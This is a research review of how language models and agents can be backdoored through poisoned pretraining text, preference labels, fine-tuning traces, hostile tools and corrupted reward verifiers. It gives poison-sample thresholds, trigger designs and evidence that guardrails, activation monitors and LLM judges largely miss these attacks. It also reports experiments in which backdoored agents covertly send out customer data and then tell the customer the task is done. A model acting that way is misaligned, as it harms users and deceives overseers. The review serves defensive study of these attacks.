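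An attacker can tamper with a language model's training at several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. The later stages, called post-training, include supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

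### Corrupted human preferences

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models towards goals that no program can check, such as being helpful without being harmful. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then use PPO to train the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model does the same job as the coding agent's test runner.

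*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tests whether a dishonest annotator could plant a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request containing a trigger, even on subjects the annotator never touched. The annotator writes harmful requests that contain the trigger and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering part of a public set of about 42,500 comparisons and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

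The reward models were easy to corrupt. Without poison, the smaller one preferred the safer response about 73% of the time, with or without the trigger. With 212 comparisons (0.5%) corrupted, this fell to 42.5% on prompts with the trigger but was 74.5% on the rest, so a developer testing on ordinary data would not have noticed the attack. The language models were much harder to corrupt. At both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when the poison rate reached 5%, or about 2,100 comparisons.

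Rando and Tramèr attribute the difference partly to what the annotator controls. The developer may reuse the annotator's prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, but the model writes the responses and the corrupted reward model scores them. The annotator can't supply a harmful response at that stage, so the model has to produce one before the reward can reinforce it. A hostile tool faces the same difficulty. When the attack did work, the backdoor carried over to new subjects, which did not happen with fine-tuning on the same poisoned data.

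### Preference poisoning without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 10% of the comparisons were poisoned. Training raised the share of poisoned pairs in which the model favoured the attacker's response from 6.5% to 98.7% for a Pythia model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for a Qwen model. On new prompts, however, the attack success rates were only 30% for Pythia and 7% for Qwen.

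One possible explanation is that DPO trains the model to rank one response above another. If the probability of the attacker's response rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand while the alternative becomes less likely, the model has learned the preference but will still almost never write that response.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculated a minimum for an attacker who can only flip existing labels. They study a simplified model whose choices depend on a weighted sum of features. Training settles where the gradient, or slope, of the loss is zero. At the attacker's target, the clean data still produce a gradient of some size G that pushes the model away, and the flipped labels have to cancel it. Each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount of at most 2β, where β is a DPO setting that scales the effect of each comparison.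 The attacker therefore needs

number of flips ≥ G ÷ 2β

With β = 0.1 and G = 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so G will usually grow with the dataset, and so will the number of flips needed. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of flipped labels. But the attack in *DPOison-VL* (2026), on models that read both images and text, flips no labels. The attacker changes the images in ways people cannot see and contributes comparisons in which the preferred response really is better, so checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

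### Attacks that combine training stages

Later training on clean data might undo an attack on an earlier stage. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, using four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught it to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 examples (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. They then trained the models on clean preference data, and the rate fell to nearly zero with both DPO and PPO.

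A developer who saw only this result would conclude that preference training had removed the backdoor. Poisoning the reward model alone also had almost no effect under PPO, even with 5% of the comparisons corrupted. But when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both stages, the larger models complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger. They report that the smallest model resisted the combined attack, but they also label one set of successful combined attacks with that model's name, so the effect of model size is unclear.

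The difficulty that Rando and Tramèr identified may explain why the combination works. A model that nearly always refuses gives a corrupted reward model few harmful responses to reward. Poisoned fine-tuning makes such responses more common, and the corrupted rewards then keep them from disappearing. The experiments measured the outcome but did not test this mechanism directly.

With DPO, each attack added to the other's effect. Poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons gave a success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 1% of them and 0.5% of the refusals gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues treat these as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to different datasets. Half a percent of the refusals is about 22 examples. If they used the whole preference set, half a percent of that is more than 200 comparisons, so the split attack needed fewer poisoned examples than the equal percentages suggest.

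A clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and the corrupted reward model did not restore it. The strong results came from a single attacker who used the same trigger at both stages. When two attackers used different triggers, each trigger had its own effect, and the later stage's trigger dominated when both were present.

Using a rule-based verifier instead of human labels removes the risk of poisoned labels, so Sanderson and colleagues consider GRPO essentially robust to preference poisoning. This assumes that no one has tampered with the verifier. An attacker who controls the test runner can corrupt training without altering any labels, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 planted backdoors through RLVR.

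### The 250-document study

Most of these results express the attacker's effort as a percentage, which makes large models look safe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a percentage is the right measure. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and trained additional models of the two smallest sizes on half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

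The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

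The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with documents that trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service.

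Gibberish is a convenient test because researchers can measure it during pretraining, but it's more a nuisance than a danger. The only harmful behaviour in the study, complying with dangerous requests, came from poisoned fine-tuning, which happens after pretraining. Further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a pretraining backdoor survives realistic post-training, and they state that they demonstrate no complete attack. They also leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as a harmful action by an agent, needs more examples. A later study of tool-using agents, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), again found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether fine-tuning installed a backdoor, but no attack worked with fewer than 750.

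### Why the count matters more than the percentage

In the 250-document study, the number of poisoned documents an attack needed was roughly constant, so adding clean text would not weaken the attack and would make the poison harder to find. If an attack instead needed 0.1% of the training data, poisoning the largest model in the study would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used there, and a developer could weaken the attack by adding clean text. If every document in the largest model's training data were as long as the average poisoned one, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

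The number of poisoned documents probably matters because clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on more of them gives the model no examples of the correct response to it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets some of the dilution.

This may also explain why the theory for DPO reaches the opposite conclusion. Yang and colleagues consider a target policy that the clean comparisons may contradict, so more clean data means more resistance to the poison. General damage to a model may work similarly. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses how a model's perplexity on clean text rises with the poison rate, and deliberately excludes backdoors.

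Rando and Tramèr concluded that the proportion of poisoned data mattered more for their backdoor than the number of poisoned prompts. Training twice on data with 3% poison had a weaker effect than training once on data with 5%, although the model saw more poisoned prompts in total. But they did not change the size of the dataset, and repeating a prompt is not equivalent to adding a different one. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data directly, so their experiments are better evidence on this question, though not for RLHF, which they did not test.

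When an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples, larger training runs favor a hostile tool because they call it more often. A tool that gives one false reply in 1,000 delivers 250 false replies over 250,000 calls and 2,500 over 2.5 million.

### Pretraining backdoors in agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text can make a finished agent download and run a script from an address the attacker controls. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained the models as command-line agents on only clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO.

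They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on machines at a targeted company, so the attacker needs no access when the agent is deployed. The table gives the attack success rates after all post-training, averaged over three runs. "Any of 32" counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the harmful command.

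| Model size | File path, any of 32 | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of about 92% is the "any of 32" rate for the largest model. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure is appropriate because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. It is a reasonable measure of the attacker's overall chances, but a single attempt succeeded about half the time. The "any of 32" rate also varied widely between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger.

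Ordinary post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the rate for the file path was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. The increase came during clean fine-tuning, which taught the model the format agents use to issue commands. The models almost never produced the harmful command without the trigger and scored about as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

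Documents that stated the link between trigger and action as fact worked much better than imitations of conversations in which an assistant performed the action. With the file path and the largest model, the imitations reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training overwrites a response pattern more easily than apparent knowledge.

Sanderson and colleagues, by contrast, found that clean post-training reduced the effect of their fine-tuning backdoor to nearly zero. The two studies differ in many ways, but how closely the clean training matched the backdoor seems especially relevant. Sanderson's clean preference training taught the model to handle harmful requests safely, which was the behavior the backdoor disrupted. The agent study's preference data also concerned safe conversation, but its backdoor involved shell commands, and its GRPO stage used only 200 short command-line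 tasks. Clean training may remove a backdoor only when it covers similar situations, though neither study tested this separately. A commercial developer's post-training would also be far more extensive.

The 250-document result does not carry over directly to these agents. Hu and colleagues also tried a poison rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 short documents. These contained roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. With the rare string, the finished agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. The backdoor survived, but a similar amount of poison was much less effective at changing an agent's actions after post-training than at causing gibberish during pretraining.

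### Writing the examples and supplying the context

All of these attackers put something into the training data themselves. Someone who controls a tool has less influence over what the model learns to write, but may have more influence over the reward.

| Attacker | Context the model reads | Response the model learns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of poisoned documents or traces | Writes it | Writes it | None involved |
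| Dishonest annotator in RLHF | Writes some prompts | Model writes it during reinforcement learning | Influences it through the reward model |
| Hostile lookup tool | Writes part of it | Model writes it | Cannot set it |
| Hostile test runner | Writes part of it | Model writes it | Sets it |

The main obstacle for a hostile lookup tool is that the model has to complete the attack. Suppose an attacker needs 750 traces in which the agent installs their package. A data poisoner can write those traces directly, but the tool's owner must wait for the model to follow a false recommendation and for the resulting trace to pass the developer's filter. If the model follows one recommendation in five, and half of the resulting traces pass, the tool has to return 7,500 false replies. The other 6,750 don't help the attacker but remain in the logs, where a developer could find them.

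A second obstacle is that fine-tuning conventionally masks tool output from the loss, as Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) note in *Kerkoporta*. Pretraining has no such mask, so the poisoned documents in the agent study trained the model on every false statement they contained. If a developer added old tool logs to a pretraining corpus, the model would also be trained on any false statements in those logs.

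The attacker also needs a trigger that still occurs after the developer disconnects the tool. A data poisoner can put any trigger into a user's request. A tool can put one into its own replies, but a feature of the agent's tasks would last longer because the replies stop when the tool is disconnected. For example, the lookup tool could give false recommendations only for work with dates, which the agent would keep encountering afterwards. The file-path results suggest that ordinary features of a request can serve as triggers, though the attackers in that study wrote the training text themselves.

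Some of the same differences help the attacker. A success filter discards failed attacks, but it also marks the ones that pass as good examples. If a hostile tool causes a harmful action in 100 of 1,000 traces, and its package is useful enough that 80% of those traces pass compared with 40% of the rest, the filter keeps 80 harmful traces and 360 clean ones. This raises the share of harmful traces from 10% to 18%. The model also chooses the harmful actions and writes them in its own words, so a search for text that looks out of place may miss them.

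A hostile tool can also adapt. Souly and colleagues point out that a data poisoner has to choose the examples first, and the defender can then inspect the dataset. A hostile tool chooses each reply when the query arrives, so it can behave well during an inspection, and a developer can check only the replies it has already given.

Timing may matter most, because poisoned web text has to survive all of post-training, while a tool acts during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with less clean training still to come. One tool can also act at both stages. For example, a hostile test runner could let bad traces into the fine-tuning data and later reward the same behaviour during reinforcement learning. Sanderson and colleagues succeeded with a similar combination, although each part failed on its own. Their experiments used a learned reward model and PPO, so they do not show that the combination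 would work with a verifier and GRPO. They still give developers a reason to test a tool's effect on the whole training process, since testing each stage separately could miss this kind of attack.

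## Poisoned tool outputs in agent fine-tuning data, from 2025

In *Malice in Agentland*, first released in October 2025, Boisvert and colleagues tested whether a hostile tool can plant a backdoor in an agent by corrupting the traces it learns from. They also planted poisoned traces directly and fine-tuned models that already had a backdoor. Comparing these cases helps separate the tool's effect from the effect of poisoned data in general.

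### From the teacher's traces to the student's behaviour

In this experiment, a developer fine-tunes a small student model on traces from a larger teacher model. The attacker never edits the traces directly but controls a tool or some of the web pages the teacher visits, and adds instructions there telling the teacher to send information about the user or the task to an outside server. If the teacher obeys and then finishes its task, the trace shows the task done well, with one harmful step.

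Boisvert and colleagues built this attack in two settings. In τ-Bench, an agent acts as a customer-service representative who uses tools to look up and change orders, while a second model plays the customer. The hostile tool was disguised as a service for logging compliance checks, and its replies described transferring the customer's details as a required step. In WebArena, an agent operates websites through a browser, and the instructions were in a part of the page that the agent reads but a human visitor does not see.

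In τ-Bench, 200 of the 4,000 training samples (5%) were poisoned, and in WebArena, 1,242 of about 54,000 (2.3%) were. The τ-Bench student did what the attacker wanted in 17% of tests without the poisoned training and in 100% with it. The WebArena rate rose from 41% to 91.65%.

A trigger that a model has never seen should have no effect on it, so the high starting rates of 17% and 41% suggest that the test text still contained instructions that an ordinary model sometimes follows. If so, the training made prompt injection, which had worked only some of the time, work almost every time. That is a serious effect, but once the developer disconnects the tool, an attacker would need another way to put similar text in front of the agent. The direct-poisoning tests are clearer evidence of a backdoor, because their trigger was a harmless-looking notice that contained no instructions.

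The experiment also leaves some doubt about how much effort the attack takes. The paper describes 5% and 2.3% as the rate at which the researchers injected instructions, and elsewhere as the effective poison rate. The injection rate and the poison rate are equal only if the teacher obeyed every injection. If it obeyed one in four, producing 200 poisoned samples would take 800 injections, and the other 600 would leave traces in which the teacher read the instructions and ignored them. If the developer kept those traces, the student would learn from them to ignore such instructions.

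### Why the test scores did not reveal the attack

Developers usually check a fine-tuned agent by measuring how many tasks it completes, and by that measure the poisoned agents looked successful. On τ-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter student completed 22.6% of tasks before fine-tuning and 43.8% after training on the poisoned traces. On WebArena, an 8-billion-parameter student went from 0.6% to 16.3%.

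These gains came from the ordinary work by a stronger model that made up most of each poisoned dataset, not from the poison. The same 7-billion-parameter student completed 41.7% of the τ-Bench tasks after fine-tuning on clean traces. That is two points from the poisoned student's score, well within the margin of error for 115 tasks run three times, so the poisoned agent was about as good as a clean one. Boisvert and colleagues describe the improvement as masking the backdoor, which is right if the improvement is understood as relative to a model with no fine-tuning.

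The harmful step also didn't stop the agent from completing its task. In the paper's example trace of the direct-poisoning attack, the agent sends off a customer's data, carries on with the order and tells the customer that everything is done. Because the benchmark checks the order, a developer who kept only successful attempts would keep this one too. A test without the trigger would not expose the problem either.

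Direct poisoning may do some damage. The clean 7-billion-parameter student scored 41.7%, while those trained on data with 5%, 25% and 50% poisoned traces scored 35.4%, 36.5% and 39.1%. The clean 3-billion-parameter student scored 36.8%, and its poisoned counterparts scored 33.0%, 34.5% and 29.6%. All six poisoned students did worse than their clean counterparts, although most of the gaps are too small to be strong evidence individually. To detect poisoning this way, a developer would have to train a second model on data known to be clean, and anyone with enough clean data would not need the poisoned set.

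### How many samples and how large a model

In the direct-poisoning experiments, the attacker poses as a data supplier and hands over finished traces. For τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt 500 retail tasks ten times each, with GPT-4o playing the customer, and kept the successful attempts. In some of these traces, they then put the trigger into a tool's reply and added a harmful tool call immediately after it. This method doesn't depend on the teacher model's obedience, so it better measures how much poisoned data it takes to corrupt the student.

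The attack's success rate jumped between 80 and 100 poisoned samples. The attack had no effect with 40 samples, succeeded about 1% of the time with 80, and succeeded 97% of the time with 100. A developer who tested only up to 80 samples would have concluded that there was hardly any danger. The sharp rise could also help a defender, because removing 20 of 100 poisoned samples would almost eliminate the backdoor, but an attacker who knows this will supply more than the minimum.

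A hundred samples is a small number, of the same order as the 250 documents that sufficed in pretraining, but the number needed varies. The attacks in *SilentCall* needed several times as many, and in *Malice in Agentland* the size of the student model made a large difference. The table gives attack success rates for two Qwen students that learned from poisoned retail traces. The airline columns show results for the same models in a customer-service domain that the poisoned traces did not cover.

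| Poison rate | 3 billion, retail | 3 billion, airline | 7 billion, retail | 7 billion, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.0% | 1.0% | 99.7% | 82.1% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 36.8% | 100% | 91.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 54.6% | 100% | 98.1% |

At a 5% poison rate, the smaller student partly learned the backdoor on retail tasks and learned practically none of it on airline tasks, while the larger student learned a backdoor that mostly carried over to airline tasks. Two sizes from one model family are weak evidence of a trend, but the result suggests that better models learn the link between trigger and action from fewer examples and apply it more generally, which would be bad news for developers of larger agents.

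The owner of a hostile tool may see only one kind of work during training, such as retail orders, and the developer may later use the agent for something else. In the airline results, this change of domain offered little protection for the larger student.

### Whether clean training removes the backdoor

A developer who discovers the hostile tool might disconnect it and keep training on clean data to try to repair the model. Boisvert and colleagues tested a closely related case, in which someone downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it for their own purposes. They started from models trained with 50% poisoned data. On τ-Bench, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean samples. On WebArena, it stayed near 100% after thousands of clean samples.

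They also tried LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The τ-Bench rate was still 100% with either 500 or 1,000 clean samples. Task success rose from 12.0% for an untrained model to 18.7% with 500 samples and 17.3% with 1,000, but these gains mean little with only 25 test tasks.

The test conditions were fairly favorable to the attacker. Half of the original training data was poisoned, many times what the attack needed. Each clean τ-Bench set contained only 70 airline examples, and the rest were general tool-use conversations. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. In the full fine-tuning runs, it was a tenth of the rate used to plant the backdoor, and the model made two passes through the data instead of five. A longer or more forceful repair might work better.

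More of the same data would probably not be enough, however, because it would still not contain the trigger. A developer could write examples of the right response if they knew what the hostile tool returned, but would otherwise be relying mostly on luck.

### Whether filtering would catch the poisoned traces

Before training, a developer could screen the data for poisoned traces, such as one in which a shop's assistant sends a customer's address to an outside server, using guardrail models, which are language models or classifiers trained to flag unsafe text. In an earlier version of the paper, Boisvert and colleagues screened the traces with two of them, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, and found detection rates similar to or below the false positive rates. Filtering at those rates doesn't help, because it removes about the same proportion of clean traces as poisoned ones, or a larger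 proportion.

The later version tested four guardrails as data filters. The results were less bleak, with one detection rate of 69.3%. The reported number of poisoned WebArena samples left after filtering is 372, but a 69.3% detection rate would leave 381 of the 1,242. Rounding the rate up to 70% gives the lower figure.

The nine-sample discrepancy doesn't matter, because both numbers are well over three times the 100 samples that were enough in the direct-poisoning test. The backdoor still might not survive such a filter, since the number of poisoned samples needed depends on the model and the data, and 200 samples gave the 3-billion-parameter student only a 47% attack success rate. But a filter that catches seven in ten poisoned samples cannot be relied on when the attack needs so few.

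The researchers also ran LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian while the finished agents worked, and stopped the task whenever a guardrail flagged what the agent had read or done. For the student models trained on traces from the hostile environment, the attack success rate on τ-Bench remained 100% with either guardrail. On WebArena, it fell from 91.65% to 84.55% with LlamaFirewall and did not fall with Granite Guardian. In the retail tests, LlamaFirewall raised false alarms on only 0.3% to 3.2% of tasks, but it hardly ever detected the attack.

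Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to context. The guardrails were designed to detect problems such as injected instructions, insecure code and harmful content. Agents ordinarily send data to other services, and doing so was harmful here only because the customer did not ask for it. A filter that examines single steps cannot distinguish requested transfers from unrequested ones. This explanation fits the direct-poisoning results very well but fits the environment attack less well, because the trace in that attack contained overt instructions to an AI system, which an injection filter should detect.

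A third kind of defence, Watch the Weights, monitors patterns of activity inside the model and flags those that differ from a sample of normal use. It detected every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena, so its detection rate is little evidence that it can distinguish attacks from harmless tasks. The researchers attribute the false alarms on τ-Bench to the sample of normal use, which consisted mainly of general tool-use conversations and so made airline tasks look abnormal. They still call the method theoretically sound, a claim these results neither support nor refute.

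Finally, they asked three GPT-5 models to judge the agents' actions. The table shows the share of harmful and harmless cases that each judge flagged.

| Judge | WebArena, harmful | WebArena, harmless | τ-Bench, harmful | τ-Bench, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

GPT-5 mini caught every attack on WebArena without flagging any harmless actions, but on τ-Bench it missed every attack and flagged most of the harmless actions. Boisvert and colleagues again attribute the gap to context, but the experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the judges received different instructions. The attack was to smuggle out data, and only the WebArena instructions listed that among the things to look for. The omission may explain part of the failure on τ-Bench, but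 it would not explain why the largest judge did so much worse than the smaller ones on WebArena.

False alarms also do less harm in data screening than in a live service. If GPT-5 nano screened 4,000 traces, 200 of them poisoned, at the τ-Bench rates from the table, it would remove 175 of the poisoned traces and about 2,250 of the 3,800 clean ones. Roughly 1,570 traces would remain, 25 of them poisoned. The developer would lose more than half of the good data, but 25 is below the number at which the direct attack began to work. The researchers measured these rates on a running agent, so this is only an illustration. It suggests that a filter can raise too many false alarms for deployment and still be worth using on training data.

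### What the experiment leaves open

The students learned only by imitation, whereas most developers now add reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this difference does not really limit their findings, because rewards based on the outcome are unlikely to remove the harmful step and may reinforce it. This is plausible, and the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining did survive a short GRPO stage. But the claim has not been demonstrated, and it does not cover whether a hostile tool could plant the behaviour during reinforcement learning, when there is no teacher to copy.

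The students were also small and not very capable. The WebArena student still failed about five tasks in six after training. The researchers had extended the web agent's actions to include calls to outside services. They regard this as natural for such agents, and many deployed agents can make these calls, but an agent that couldn't make them could not have carried out this particular attack.

The study's biggest gap as evidence about hostile tools is that its tool returned instructions. In the earlier coding example, this would be a package-lookup tool that tells the agent to upload the company's source code, which an attentive developer or a well-trained teacher might well refuse to do. A tool that simply recommends the wrong package would give an injection filter nothing to detect and the teacher no reason for suspicion. It might therefore be more dangerous, or it might be less dangerous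 because the student would have to pick up a preference from many unremarkable choices instead of a single striking action. The study has no data on tools of this kind.

### How an outsider could take over a tool

In the tool-poisoning scenario, Boisvert and colleagues assume that the attacker controls a tool. In several incidents in 2026, outsiders got into widely used developer software. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that agent frameworks depend on dozens of Python packages, and that an attacker can get in through a package with a lookalike name, a maintainer's stolen account or a malicious update.

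The best-documented case began with Trivy, Aqua's open-source scanner that checks software for known security problems. According to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers used a configuration mistake to obtain a privileged access token in late February. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not completely, so the attackers kept some access. On 19 March they published a malicious version of the scanner. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of a component that runs Trivy in other projects' automated build systems.

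A version tag is a label that points to a particular state of the code, and whoever controls the project can move it. Projects that referenced an old, trusted version by its tag therefore received new, malicious code without changing anything. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) puts the exposure at about three hours for the scanner and about twelve for that component. The attackers returned on 22 March and published more malicious images.

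One of Trivy's users was LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use many language models through one interface. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, say they currently believe that its build system ran the compromised scanner, which could read the credentials for publishing new releases. The build system did not require a verified version of the scanner, and it kept the publishing credentials where every step could read them. On 24 March, attackers used the stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

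Accounts differ on how long the compromised LiteLLM versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says about three hours. Snyk also puts LiteLLM's downloads at 3.4 million a day. That average rate would give about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 425,000 in three hours, but many would have been of older, clean versions, so fewer machines must have been infected. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that the first person to raise the alarm was a researcher whose computer the malware had disrupted. Malware that caused less disruption might have gone undetected for longer.

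LiteLLM rebuilt its release process afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes isolated environments and stronger checks, and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade-press report, also mentions signed images and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges.

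LiteLLM first said that the attackers had used access tokens belonging to three engineers, probably taken from the logs of an internal server that was reachable from the internet. It has since warned that parts of its early account were inaccurate or incomplete. The package's signature correctly showed that it came from LiteLLM's pipeline, but that gave no protection once the attackers controlled the pipeline. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, points out that signatures and records of origin improve transparency but do not establish that a component behaves safely.

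These windows of a few hours could still be long enough to poison a training run. If a developer collected traces at a steady pace over 60 hours, a tool that returned false outputs for three of them would affect 5% of the traces, the same share that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned on τ-Bench. The windows also measure only how long people could download the malicious version. Machines that have already installed it could keep running it after it is removed from the public registry, until someone notices.

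### Whether any of these attacks targeted training

The attackers wanted credentials, and none of the reports describes an attempt to change what a model learns. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) reports that the March malware collected credentials and files and sent them to an outside server. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) lists cloud logins, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets among its targets, and quotes an FBI official who expected further break-ins and extortion. Researchers attribute the March attacks to TeamPCP, a criminal group, and such groups usually make money in these ways.

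The October malware targeted AI systems more directly. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malware searched for the login files of coding agents such as Codex and Claude, and tried to extract stored credentials and model settings from LiteLLM's own database. The report describes theft, but gives no evidence that the malware altered replies or training data.

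Other programs act on Trivy's results, and the attackers, who controlled its code, could have made it report that a vulnerable program was safe. Instead, according to Aqua, the malicious component carried out the theft and then ran the genuine scan, so that users saw the output they expected. Correct output is the best way to hide a theft, but someone trying to corrupt an agent's training would have to falsify the output, with the added risk that somebody checks it.

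LiteLLM is in an even more sensitive position because it often sits between an application and the companies that supply the models. If a developer collected traces through it, a malicious version could in principle rewrite both the teacher's answers and the tool replies that the teacher reads. It would also run with the privileges of the process that loaded it, so it might be able to edit the stored traces directly. An attacker with that much access would not need to manipulate the teacher model. The incidents therefore show attackers gaining more access than the tool attack requires, and they provide little evidence about weaker attackers, such as the operator of a search service that the agent calls over the network.

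Less is known about what happened to the stolen credentials. Help Net Security reported that in August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. These links do not prove that anyone broke into the companies. But an attacker could use a cloud login stolen in March to get into a store of training data months later, and an investigation of the original malware would not reveal the intrusion.

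## False rewards from a corrupted verifier, 2025 to 2026

The student models in *Malice in Agentland* learned only by copying a teacher. In reinforcement learning, a hostile tool has to influence which of the model's own attempts earn a reward, and it can do this most directly when it is the verifier. Several groups measured the effect of false verdicts in 2025 and 2026, but most studied accidental errors, which differ in important ways from an attacker's.

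### How false verdicts change the advantages

In the date-reading task, two of eight attempts were correct. An uncorrupted test runner gave the correct attempts an advantage of +1.73 each and the wrong ones −0.58 each. An attacker who controlled the test runner could fail both correct attempts and pass three wrong ones that all import the same package.

Three of the eight rewards are now 1, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. The three accepted attempts each get 0.625 ÷ 0.484, or about +1.29. The other five get −0.375 ÷ 0.484, or about −0.77. Training makes the package more likely and the correct code less likely.

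The three wrong attempts that lack the package also get −0.77, so training still discourages mistakes that don't help the attacker. The average reward has risen from 0.25 to 0.375. As the model imports the package more often, the test runner passes more attempts, so the model appears to be improving in the developer's log.

### The point at which learning reverses

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how unreliable a verifier can be before training goes wrong. Their answer depends on two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct attempts that the verifier passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts that it passes. The difference between them is called Youden's index:

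J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that guesses at random, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

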